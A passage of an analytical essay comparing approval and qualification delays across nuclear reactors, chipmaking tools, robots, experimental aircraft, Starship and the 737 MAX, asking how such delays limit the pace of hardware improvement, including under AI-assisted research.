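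In November, the NRC also limited its independent advisory committee to novel and safety-significant issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. This would have saved Kairos little time, because the committee's step took four weeks for Hermes and less than three for Hermes 2. Another new rule, described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), lets applicants use data from government demonstration reactors.

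*NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) reports a proposal that could allow the regulator to license a microreactor within six months to a year of accepting an application. If factories could make microreactors quickly, the review would take up a much larger share of each generation's time than it does for a large plant.

Reviews have become faster, but the order explains only some of this. Hermes 2 received its permit six months before the order, 14 months after the NRC accepted its application. The NRC approved NuScale's second design within a week of the order, after about 22 months of review. The NRC's familiarity with the earlier designs better explains the speed of both reviews.

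The best evidence for faster reviews under the order is the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River project, the country's first small modular reactor to receive a construction permit. NRC (2026) gives the review time as 14 months. But the NRC had already spent more than three years on a review before issuing an early site permit for Clinch River in 2019, so the 14 months understate the total time it spent on the project. The Authority still needs an operating licence.

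### Repeat building in South Korea

South Korean companies have built reactors much faster than American companies, especially when they repeated a design. They began Hanbit 5 and 6, two OPR-1000 reactors, in 1997, and both were in service by the end of 2002. Each took about five years, half as long as the first new unit at Vogtle.

Licensing is only one difference between South Korea's reactor projects and Vogtle. The state-controlled utility Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power owns South Korea's reactors and has ordered standard designs in pairs, often for existing plant sites. The same companies supplied design, heavy components and construction for successive projects, so their workers kept their skills. State backing also made it easier to finance the next plant before the last had earned back its cost. Vogtle's builders had to revive an industry that had started hardly any reactors for decades.

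The next Korean design, the larger APR1400, took longer. The country's regulator had approved the design by 2003, but construction of the first unit began only in 2008, and the unit entered service in December 2016. During construction, the builders had to replace cables with falsified test certificates. Design approval could not have delayed the project in those 13 years.

NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors* also lists the APR1400 as a certified design, but no American utility has built one. Certification did not provide the customers, suppliers and construction crews that the reactor had in Korea.

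China's experience with the AP1000 supports the same explanation. The builders there worked under a different regulator but still had the problems of a first unit. Sanmen 1, the first AP1000 in China, took more than nine years from first concrete to commercial operation, while Chinese companies were completing familiar designs in five or six.

### How few generations are complete

Of the six designs in the three American pairs, only the AP1000 has reached commercial operation. In none of the pairs did designers learn from the first reactor's operation before obtaining approval for the second. The nearest case is Westinghouse's application to update the AP1000 with experience from Vogtle. When Nuclear Engineering International reported on the application, some two decades after the original certification, the NRC was still checking whether it was complete.

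South Korea has moved from one large standard reactor design to another once, from the OPR-1000 to the APR1400. The first units of the two designs entered service at least about 18 years apart, depending on which early reactors count as OPR-1000s. One transition is enough to measure how long reviews and construction took, but not to tell whether the time between reactor generations is getting shorter.

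## Chipmaking tools and process generations

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on thin silicon discs called wafers. It needs no government certificate comparable to an aircraft's, so a chipmaker may start production on a new model as soon as it trusts the machine. Establishing that trust, a process called qualification, usually takes years and is the industry's recurring delay. Chipmakers have completed many more generations than reactor builders, so their dates allow a better test of whether a delay in every generation slows improvement.

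### From delivery to volume production

The Dutch company ASML makes the world's only commercial machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest layers of advanced chips. It tests each machine in its own factory and then ships it in pieces. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reports that the first machine of the newest type arrived at an Intel plant in Oregon in 250 crates, and that 250 engineers from the two companies would need about six months to install it and more time to calibrate it.

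The machine then goes through acceptance testing, in which the customer checks under factory-like conditions that it meets the contract's terms for performance, accuracy and throughput (Bits&Chips, *Intel begins acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). Even after acceptance, long stops for repairs and adjustments can prevent a chipmaker from testing the machine for production (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML’s high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that showing a new platform is mature typically takes 12 to 18 months from the first shipment of production machines (van Gerven, 2025, *Shipment of ASML’s high-NA tools to start “within a few months”*).

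The chipmaker must also adapt everything around the machine, including the masks that carry the pattern, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer and the design software. A change to one affects the others, so engineers repeatedly process test wafers, measure the results and adjust. Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) put this work at two to three years for the newest machines, although ASML already considered them technically ready.

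Finally, the chipmaker has to prove the yield, the share of working chips on a wafer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, did this in stages for its N2 process. More than a year before volume production, over 80% of its test memories worked, according to AnandTech's *TSMC performance and yields of 2nm on track* (2024). TSMC then made a limited run of about 5,000 wafers, known as risk production. TechNode's *TSMC completes risk production of 2nm process with 5000 wafers* (2025) reported the run complete in early January 2025. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2025. By then, customers had spent about three years on validation, according to Hutcheson's *TSMC's N2 Production Launch* (2026).

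These steps overlap, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total time. Some also get shorter when more machines are running. The newest machines had processed 500,000 wafers by February 2026 and more than 1.35 million by mid-July, so ASML gathered more evidence about their faults in those five months than in the two years before.

Process development is harder to speed up. If a wafer takes three months to pass through the factory and engineers need ten successive rounds of changes, the work takes at least two and a half years, however quickly they analyse the results. Processing more wafers in each round may reduce the number of rounds but can't shorten any of them.

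No law prescribes the tests for a chipmaking tool, so the toolmaker and its customer can rearrange them. eeNews Europe's *ASML sees fast shipments of chip equipment hit results* (2022) describes how ASML skipped some factory tests and left final testing and acceptance to the customer's site. ASML could not count the revenue until the customer accepted the machine, but the customer could start production sooner. Boeing can't make a similar deal with an airline, because neither company can waive the FAA's tests.

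Buyers may wait longer for a machine to arrive than for its tests to finish. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that demand for ASML's machines will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers already want to secure orders for 2030. This shortage limits how much chipmakers can produce, but it slows improvement only if engineers can't get the few machines they need to develop the next process.

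### How long extreme-ultraviolet lithography took

EUV machines print finer lines than earlier machines because they use light of a shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres compared with 193 for the best of their predecessors. *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), a history published by ASML, begins with the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita, who projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s and met a sceptical audience. ASML started its own programme in 1997, led from the start by Jos Benschop, who later admitted that he had once predicted volume production for 2006. A small team began building a prototype in 2001, and in August 2006 ASML shipped two research machines, one to Belgium and one to New York State. A pre-production model followed in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. The first commercial product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

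Qualification explains only part of the six years between the production model and the phone. The light source fires a laser twice at each of 50,000 tin droplets a second, and for years it was too weak. *EUVL into production* (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009) specified 125 wafers an hour for the 2013 model. That speed required 250 watts of EUV light, which ASML's engineers achieved only after many setbacks. Customers began to invest heavily in 2018, when the source was strong enough. Much of the time that appears to be testing was therefore spent developing the light source. Benschop adds that chipmakers needed one or two process generations of their own to learn to use the machines.

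A chart from the chip industry's 2001 roadmap, which TestConX reproduces, allows about two years from the first test version of a new machine to volume production, but EUV took 13 years.

ASML designed new EUV machines before earlier ones had been proven in a factory. According to ASML (2008), it had finished designing its first production system by September 2008, using what it had learned from its two research machines. This was two years after those machines shipped and 11 years before the first phone with a chip made using EUV. The specifications for the 2013 model date from 2009, before the 2010 model shipped. The designers needed to learn from how earlier machines worked in laboratories, and they could do so long before any chipmaker had qualified EUV for production.

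### High-NA machines

The newest EUV machines have a larger *numerical aperture* (NA), meaning their optics collect light from a wider range of angles. LaPedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that raising the NA from 0.33 to 0.55 lets the machines print features 1.7 times smaller. Each machine costs about $400 million, twice as much as an original EUV machine.

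Intel ordered the first High NA EUV lithography machine in 2018, and ASML later planned to have the technology in manufacturing by 2025. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) dates the first delivery to December 2023, after a decade of research and development. ASML shipped the first model meant for production in July 2025, and Intel completed acceptance tests on one that December.

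In July 2026, Intel began selling processors with some layers printed on high-NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Five months earlier, Reuters had reported that chipmakers still needed two to three years. The two reports describe different degrees of use. ASML's plan has three phases: research, trial production of one or two layers, and new processes that rely on the machines for their most critical layers. Intel's use fits the second phase, because it qualified the layers on both the old and the new machines and could continue to make the processors if the new machines failed. Fouquet expects high-volume manufacturing in 2027 and 2028, according to TrendForce.

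By September 2026, ten high-NA EUV machines were running at four customers, but they were still not reliable enough for ordinary production. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports that they were available 84% of the time in July, up from about 80% in February. ASML wanted 90% by the last quarter of the year and 93% in the longer term.

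The two EUV platforms compare as follows. The rows roughly separate invention, machine building and qualification.

| Stage | First EUV machines | High-NA machines |
|---|---|---|
| Research until the first machine reached a user | mid-1980s to 2006, about 20 years | about ten years, to December 2023 |
| First research machine to first production model | 2006 to 2013, 7 years | December 2023 to July 2025, 1.6 years |
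| First production model to first volume product | 2013 to 2019, 6 years | July 2025 to July 2026, 1 year |

The second platform was quicker at every stage, partly because it uses the same wavelength and draws on much of the experience gained with the first. Some customers told ASML that high-NA machines were well ahead of the first EUV machines at the same age (ASML, 2025). However, the last row overstates the new machines' advantage, because Intel's first product uses them for only a few layers. The stage would last about two to three years if it ended with the full production that Fouquet expects.

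If AI had cut the ten years of research to one, but the four years from the first delivery to full production at the end of 2027 had stayed the same, the whole project would have taken five years instead of 14, making it only 2.8 times as fast. But much of those four years was spent on engineering that AI might also speed up.

These dates also matter for forecasts of how fast AI could improve its own hardware. Forethought's paper on three feedback loops says better chip technology would take many months. When a reader objected that improvements to ASML's machines presumably take longer, the authors agreed. Ord allows decades for a successor to EUV, which is in line with the 22 years between the start of ASML's programme and the first phone with an EUV-made chip. In his paper for Forethought, he doubts that the quickest loops can make up for the slow ones, arguing that they cover only a tiny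 part of what improves AI research and would soon stop producing gains if the rest stayed the same. But EUV took decades at the pace of human research, so its history is weak evidence about how long a successor would take if AI did most of the work.

A new platform may spread slowly even after it works. TSMC has no near-term plan to introduce high-NA machines, and Samsung intends to use them for a process it expects around 2030. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, argues that adoption now depends mostly on whether chipmakers can justify the cost. Larger masks would make the machines 40% more productive, but ASML aims to introduce them only in 2033, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). Mask makers, software firms and suppliers of materials and handling equipment must first change their products.

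### Government approvals that recur

Chipmakers need some government approvals repeatedly. In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it begins making a new chemical, and this review can recur in any process generation that depends on a new substance. Environmental permits are needed for each new factory, so they mainly delay extra capacity.

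Neither seems to have delayed a lithography generation. Hofman attributes the long wait for EUV to the light source, low productivity and customers' development work. The remaining obstacles for high-NA machines are cost and reliability.

Export controls have a much larger effect than testing delays. Faster testing would not help Chinese chipmakers, because the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. They can't buy even a model that others have used for years.

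### Several process generations at once

A chipmaker's *process generation*, or node, is the full set of manufacturing steps for chips with features of a given size. The best period for testing the overlap formula is around 2000, because the names of the generations still described real dimensions then. Each generation was supposed to shrink lengths to about 0.7 of their previous size, which halves the area of a circuit and doubles the number that fit on a chip. In its 1994 roadmap, the American industry expected one such step every three years, but chipmakers took about two years per step. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) dates actual production of the 250-nanometre generation to 1998, the 180-nanometre generation to 2000 and the 130-nanometre generation to 2002.

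Between 1998 and 2002, the area of a circuit shrank by a factor of 3.7, and density doubled every 2.1 years. Developing a generation took longer than that. The 2001 roadmap scheduled the first test machines for two years before production, and their makers had to design and build them before that. If the whole process took four years and work on each generation had started only after the last was finished, density would have doubled only every four years.

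In the overlap formula, one full gain takes (1 − q)s + qL years, where q is here the share of the gain that depends on qualified technology, s is the time between generations, and L is the age of the qualified technology. If a full gain is a doubling, s is two years and L is four years, then a doubling time of 2.1 years gives a q of about 0.06. If L were ten years, q would be below 0.02. Both values are small enough to be rounding effects.

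This result follows partly from the method of calculation, because the industry defined its target relative to the previous generation. The production dates don't show whether engineers could have achieved more than a doubling by waiting for qualified technology. But they do rule out the possibility that work on each generation had to wait until the previous one was qualified.

TSMC's more recent generations overlap too. The following dates come from AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*, except where noted. The N2 date comes from a TSMC statement quoted in eeNews Europe's *2nm chip ramp*, and the A14 date comes from TweakTown's *TSMC plans next-gen A14 process node (1.4nm) production for 2028* (2025).

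| Process | Start of volume production | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | April 2018 | |
| N5 | April 2020 | 2 years |
| N3 | second half of 2022 | about 2.5 years |
| N2 | last quarter of 2025 | about 3 years |
| A14 | planned for 2028 | about 2.5 years |

TSMC was reporting progress on N2 in the first half of 2022, before N3 had entered production, and N2 arrived in late 2025, so it took at least three and a half years to develop. If each generation after N7 had taken that long and had started only after the previous one was finished, N2 would have arrived in late 2028. If each had taken five years, it would have arrived in 2033. In April 2025, TSMC was developing N2 and three related processes at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025).

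TSMC made only one major change in N2, a new type of transistor, and left a new way of supplying power to the chip for a later process. This limited the risk of carrying faults from one unproven generation into the next. Hutcheson calls N2 a risk-management node for this reason, and gives 65% odds that it will be a stepping stone to A16. TSMC also applied what it had learned from older processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025) reports that two quarters before mass production, N2 had fewer defects than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage, although none of those used the new transistor.

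Even with overlap, progress is slower than it was around 2000. TSMC's intervals between generations have lengthened from two years to three, and the gains are smaller. According to SemiWiki, N2 fits 15% more transistors of mixed types into the same area than N3E, an improved version of N3 that entered production in mid-2023. It also uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. At that rate, density would double every 12 years and energy efficiency every five or six. The most likely cause is that each step has become physically harder, since qualification was also part of every generation when progress was faster.

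The long wait for EUV is the clearest example of how chipmakers avoid serial dependence. Between 1998 and 2018, the industry went from 250-nanometre chips to N7 in ten steps, one every two years, while ASML was still trying to make EUV work. (The later names no longer match any dimension on the chip.) Chipmakers kept using the older light sources and printed the finest layers in several exposures instead of one. This cost more, but new generations of chips did not have to wait for EUV.

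Chipmakers can use several exposures on the older EUV machines until high-NA models are ready. But Reuters reports that these machines are approaching the limit of what they can print for complex AI chips. Once several exposures no longer suffice, a new process will have to wait the full time it takes to qualify the high-NA machines.

### Old chips as tools for designing new ones

Chips are also tools for making better chips. Engineers use computers to simulate transistors, check a circuit's logic and arrange billions of components. They also need computers to design the masks used to print circuits. Light blurs fine patterns, so software has to distort the shapes on the mask to make them print correctly. In 2023, the chip designer Nvidia said that its processors could finish a mask calculation overnight that had previously taken two weeks.

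Faster chips help engineers develop the next generation, but engineers seldom need the newest ones. If the newest processor is twice as fast as the last, a firm that needs 1,000 of them can usually do the same work with 2,000 of the older kind. It pays more for hardware and electricity but doesn't have to wait. This fails only for calculations that engineers cannot split among many processors, and even then the loss may be small. If a design takes 24 months, including four months of such calculations, processors twice as fast would save two months. A firm that waited a year for them would lose ten months.

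A newly qualified chip also adds little computing power at first. If it is twice as fast as the chips in use and factories replace a fifth of the world's stock in a year, total computing power rises by only 20% that year. If AI systems did the design work, their number would depend on this total, so a delay in qualifying the newest chip would slow their work gradually. A shortage of factories could slow it more.

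AI has already contributed to chip design. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. Google added the simplified circuit to a forthcoming chip after checking that it still gave correct results. Such work can make chips faster to design or improve the design itself, but the factory still has to develop and qualify the process for making them.

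AI could save time there mainly by choosing better experiments. If it cut the ten rounds of test wafers in the earlier example to five, process development would take 15 months instead of 30. Published schedules do not yet include a saving that large. In February 2026, chipmakers still expected to take two to three years to bring high-NA machines into production, and TSMC's target date for A14 is nearly as long after N2 as N2 was after N3.

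## Hardware revised without a full new approval

Aircraft, reactors and lithography machines are all complicated and expensive, so their records can't show how fast they would improve if nobody had to approve them. If approval is the main limit on how fast hardware improves, machines that makers can revise without a new certificate should improve much faster.

### Factory machines and robots

Robots and machine tools can do more than other hardware to help build their own successors, and they need far less approval than aircraft or reactors. In the United States, no agency approves a factory robot's design before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration makes employers responsible for protecting workers from machines, and its inspectors normally come after installation, if at all. It requires a recognised private laboratory to have tested most electrical equipment, but the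 manufacturer can rely on its own tests for equipment built for one particular customer, provided the employer keeps the data.

The European Union relies mainly on manufacturers' own declarations of conformity. The maker of an ordinary industrial robot assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the robot meets the safety requirements and attaches the CE mark. No official examines the design first. A firm that builds a machine for its own factory counts as the manufacturer and must make the same declaration before using it. Machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt.

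A new Machinery Regulation will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. Machines that reach the EU market before then must comply with the directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The regulation requires an outside body to check the conformity of six kinds of product. Two of these involve machine learning: safety components whose behaviour wholly or partly evolves through it, and machines with such safety systems built in. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. The regulation's wording leaves unclear whether a system that engineers train once and then freeze counts as self-evolving.

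In their *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked the European Commission to postpone the checks on AI by at least 24 months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 aligned the regulation with the EU's AI Act, but a Northern Ireland Assembly document on that amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the general start date.

The new checks need not delay every generation of robots. For a machine with a built-in learning system, the outside body examines only that system, so a maker could improve the arms and motors without a new examination. The maker can also ask the outside body to approve its quality system for design and production instead of examining each type. Or it can put the robots behind a fence with an ordinary interlock, so that no learning system has to protect anyone. If the safety system changed in every generation, each examination took six months, and each model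 depended on the one before it, a generation that now takes a year would take 18 months.

China requires certification for a catalogue of products that includes cars, household appliances and some electrical parts. The catalogue has not included complete industrial robots, but their makers can apply for a voluntary robot certificate.

Ordinary factory robots therefore face almost no approval lag in any of the three places, yet the world's stock of robots took six years to double. Price, demand and the robots' limited abilities must have slowed growth. The doubling time shows that removing approval doesn't guarantee fast growth, but it is weak evidence about how fast designs could improve, because it mainly tracks how many robots were added.

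Li and colleagues' theorem about fixed delays does not apply to factory robots, because current law leaves robot makers largely free to use new models in their own plants immediately. Governments allow this partly because a fence can contain the danger, and they might not allow it for robots that worked among the public or built whole factories unsupervised.

### Prototypes in flight

An aircraft maker doesn't need a type certificate to fly a prototype. The FAA can issue an experimental certificate for research, for tests to support a later application, or for amateur-built aircraft. The agency limits where these aircraft may fly and forbids them from carrying passengers or cargo for payment.

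Joby flew full-size prototypes of its air taxi in 2017 and 2019, and the first aircraft from its production line in 2023, all without a type certificate. Boom first flew a small demonstrator, the XB-1, in March 2024 and flew it faster than sound ten months later. In both cases the engineers could learn from one aircraft and build the next while certification was years away.

A prototype provides only some of the data needed. Test pilots fly a well-maintained aircraft for hundreds of hours, whereas airlines fly a fleet for hundreds of thousands of hours with ordinary crews and maintenance. Boom's XB-1 also carries only one person, and the company still has to certify an airliner that carries dozens. Experimental aircraft show that design work can continue despite a long approval lag, but they can't show how long it would take to develop a safe airliner without certification.

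The freedom to experiment reduces safety. The National Transportation Safety Board found that amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the US general aviation fleet in 2011 but had 21% of its fatal accidents. Amateur pilots and unfamiliar aircraft probably explain part of the difference. Unlike airline passengers, most of the people at risk had chosen to fly in an amateur-built aircraft.

### Test reactors without an NRC licence

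The US Department of Energy can authorise its own test reactors without a licence from a separate regulator, as could its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. Engineers from Argonne National Laboratory used this freedom to build a series of small boiling-water reactors, called BORAX, at the Idaho site. They started the first in 1953 and deliberately destroyed it a year later to learn how a runaway reaction would end. The second followed in 1954, the third in 1955 and the fourth in 1956. The third briefly supplied electricity to the nearby town of Arco. A large commercial boiling-water plant opened in Illinois in 1960.

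The BORAX reactors came about a year apart, with almost no approval lag, and each used what the engineers had learned from operating the last. The modern American reactor pairs never showed this serial dependence. But the BORAX reactors were tiny, the government paid for them, and the Commission judged the safety of its own projects. It also accepted risks that few regulators would accept now. In January 1961, another small reactor at the site, SL-1, exploded when an operator pulled a control rod out too far by hand, killing all three men present.

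Freedom from licensing did not ensure a steady supply of new reactor designs. Patel (2026), in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, reports that a reactor started in June 2026 was the 53rd at the Idaho site since 1951 but the first novel design to start there in more than 50 years. The government could have authorised others during that time, but it had less money and less reason to do so.

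That reactor, the Mark-0 from a company called Antares, belongs to a pilot programme that President Trump ordered in May 2025. The order lets private developers build test reactors under the Department's authority, and set a goal of three *criticalities*, or self-sustaining chain reactions, by 4 July 2026. The Department announced four:

- Antares started the Mark-0 in early June.
- Valar Atomics started its Ward 250 in the same month, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026).
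- Deployable Energy's Unity was the third, and the Department of Energy (2026) counted the goal as met.
- Aalo Atomics started its Aalo-X early on 4 July.

No later start-up under the programme appears in the record to early December.

The Mark-0 went critical a little over four months after Antares announced that the Department had approved its preliminary safety analysis. Work on the reactor had started before that approval. Antares's supplier had been making fuel since October 2025, and Antares began machining the graphite core two weeks before the announcement. The company had also run a prototype for more than six months with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, which let it test the rest of the machine without any nuclear authorisation.

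At least three of the four reactors ran at zero power, meaning the chain reaction produced almost no heat. Such a test can confirm calculations about the core, but it provides little evidence of how fuel and metal age under heat and radiation, which takes the longest to collect. The goal also rewarded starting a reactor quickly over building a useful one. Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, calls Aalo's machine a "Critical Test Reactor".

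Government help makes it even harder to attribute the speed to lighter approval. The Department allocated scarce fuel to Antares and provided a site, and the US Air Force flew Valar's reactor to Utah. The Department also chose the participants, who had reason to propose small reactors they could finish in time.

To sell power commercially, developers will generally need the NRC's approval. A rule the agency finished in October lets them use the Department's test data, but Newsroom America reports they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A company could then build several prototypes in quick succession and wait for the NRC only once, before its first commercial model. The pilot programme can't yet show whether this works, because none of the four developers has put a second nuclear prototype into operation under it.

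### Approval between Starship flights

Both stages of SpaceX's Starship rocket are meant to return and fly again. The company improves the rocket by flying a version, finding out what fails and changing the next one. To license the launches, the FAA reviews the danger to people and property outside the company, environmental effects and a few other matters, but it does not certify that the rocket works.

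The first licence covered a single flight, as SpaceNews reported, so SpaceX needed a modification before the second. When a flight ends in a *mishap*, such as an unplanned explosion, the FAA normally also requires SpaceX to investigate, and the agency oversees the work and reviews the report. The rocket can fly again once the FAA accepts the findings or decides that another flight would be safe enough while the investigation continues.

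The table counts days from each flight to the next and gives the FAA's last dated clearance where there is one.

| Flights | Days between | Day of FAA clearance | Main events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 212 | 209 | investigation until day 141, then licence review |
| 2 to 3 | 117 | 116 | investigation until day 100, then licence review |
| 3 to 4 | 84 | 82 | investigation and licence review |
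| 4 to 5 | 129 | 128 | licence review of a new flight plan |
| 5 to 6 | 37 | before Flight 5 | one approval covered both flights |
| 6 to 7 | 58 | 28 | new version of the upper stage |
| 7 to 8 | 49 | 43 | clearance while the investigation was still open |
| 8 to 9 | 82 | 77 | investigation |
| 9 to 10 | 91 | 80 | investigation; an upper stage exploded on the ground |
| 10 to 11 | 48 | – | no accident investigation |
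| 11 to 12 | 221 | – | new version of the rocket and new launch pad |
| 12 to 13 | 63 | 52 | investigation; aborted launch and engine change |
| 13 to 14 | 66 | September 2026 | licence for the first orbital flight |
| 14 to 15 | 46 | – | preparation for catching both stages |

The average interval between flights was 93 days. In eight cases the FAA's clearance came less than two weeks before the launch. The agency's process accounts for far less than 60% of the 43 months between the first flight and the fifteenth, because SpaceX was repairing faults and building the next rocket at the same time. Its share would be about 60% only if it had been the sole obstacle until each of those eight clearances. After the first flight, the FAA (2023) listed 63 corrective actions, including redesigns to prevent leaks and fires. Payload reports that SpaceX made more than 1,000 changes to the rocket and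 launch tower before the second flight.

The wait before Flight 5 is the clearest licensing delay. SpaceX wanted to catch the returning booster at the launch tower for the first time, which required a new safety and environmental review. The company said the rocket had been ready since early August 2024, and the FAA approved the flight on 12 October. If SpaceX's account is right, the rocket waited about two months for approval. But the same approval also covered Flight 6, which followed after only 37 days, the shortest interval of all. Counting this delay alone, licensing would account for about 5% of the 43 months. The true share is between 5% and 60%, and the public dates don't allow a much narrower estimate.

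The Flight 8 investigation suggests that the lower part of the range is more likely. SpaceX took 68 days to submit its report, according to *FAA Approves Starship License Modifications*. The FAA cleared the next flight nine days later. SpaceX would have had to find the cause of the explosion even without a regulator. In July 2026, the FAA closed its review of Flight 12 (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026) eleven days before the next launch. An aborted launch attempt accounted for most of that gap.

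Excluding the interval before Flight 12, when SpaceX changed to the new version, the time between flights averaged 100 days after flights that led to an investigation and 64 days after the others. The five-week difference includes the time SpaceX needed to repair whatever had failed. The longest interval in the table involved no accident investigation. WNYC's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) describes a new generation of the rocket taking off from a new pad.

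Starship thus shows that test flights can follow one another quickly even when every version needs approval, as long as each approval takes weeks. With a one-year wait after every flight, the first fifteen flights would have taken at least 14 years. In May 2025 the FAA raised the annual limit on Texas launches from five to 25. SpaceX flew five times that year and four times in 2026 up to mid-November, so the old limit would have been just enough.

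The speed depended on wealthy investors, NASA contracts and a willingness to lose rockets. It also put other people at risk. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) describes how airliners had to change course after two Starships exploded over busy airspace in early 2025. One with 283 passengers was short of fuel and flew through a designated debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA did not suspend the licence. A regulator that accepted less risk would probably have grounded Starship for longer.

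### Changes that need no prior approval

Regulators can also approve a machine once and let its owner change it within set limits. The owner of an American nuclear plant has this permission under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* contains the current text. The owner must ask the NRC first if a change would affect the technical specifications in the licence or do any of the following:

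- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction of safety equipment, that the plant's safety report already covers
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the methods of calculation behind the original safety case

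For other changes, the owner writes an evaluation explaining why no approval is needed, keeps it on file and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. During construction under a combined licence, the summaries are due every six months.

Suppose an owner wants to replace the controls on several pumps. New controls that work the same way as the old ones probably wouldn't need a full new approval. Digital controls running identical software might, because one software fault could stop all the pumps at once. The approval delay therefore applies mainly to changes that could introduce a new danger.

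American reactors improved under the rule. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 90% in 2002, an improvement of roughly 2% a year. But the rule was already in force when their performance was poor, and the gains also came from shorter refuelling stops and better management. This kind of improvement is limited, since no plant can exceed 100%. An owner who wants to raise the maximum output needs the NRC to amend the licence. The rule helps people improve an existing plant much more than it helps them design its successor.

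Many minimal changes can add up to a large one, because the owner compares each change with the safety report as modified by earlier changes, rather than with the original. Industry guidance treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. Seven such changes could use up just over half of the original margin without prior approval, unless another limit applied first. Aircraft makers exploited a similar gap before the Changed Product Rule.

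The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed in 2026 to loosen 10 CFR 50.59. Under the proposal, owners could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. They could also replace their calculation methods without asking each time, if the NRC had approved their process for checking a model's accuracy. At present, an owner may need a licence amendment to use a better computer model even if the plant stays the same.

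The agency expects this to help new designs most. Developers of advanced reactors have little experimental data when they apply, and many plan to collect more from test reactors. Under the proposal, they could update their models as the data arrived, without what the NRC calls "repeated full NRC reviews". As with the quality systems in the EU's Machinery Regulation, officials would approve the developer's process once and then rely on it for later versions. This replaces a recurring delay with a single one, provided the developer follows the process honestly and notices when a change falls outside it.

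### How a change escaped review on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when that condition fails. Its engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down then. The FAA had delegated much of the review of this derivative to Boeing's employees.

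MCAS then changed during development. It could at first move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when two kinds of measurement both triggered it. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, allowed it to move the tail by 2.5 degrees and made it depend on one measurement, from a single sensor. Key FAA engineers did not know how much more powerful it had become, and the pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

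In both crashes, a faulty reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Each revision may have looked small, but together they allowed one broken part to bring down an airliner. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

The best argument for repeating approval is that a reviewer who examines changes one at a time can miss how they interact. Ten changes form 45 pairs that could interact, and a hundred form 4,950. If AI lets engineers revise a machine much more often, reviewing each revision separately will leave more of these pairs unexamined.

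A missed fault can also cause a longer delay than the review would have. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, longer than the 13 months between its first flight and its approval. But an extra six-month review that would prevent a 20-month grounding saves time on average only if the chance of such a grounding is above 30%, and few reviews would meet that threshold. The main purpose of reviews is to prevent deaths, which the growth formula doesn't count. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the uncorrected fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime.

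A full new approval might not have caught the fault either. The 787 went through one as an all-new design, and regulators still grounded it for about three months in 2013 after two of its batteries overheated.
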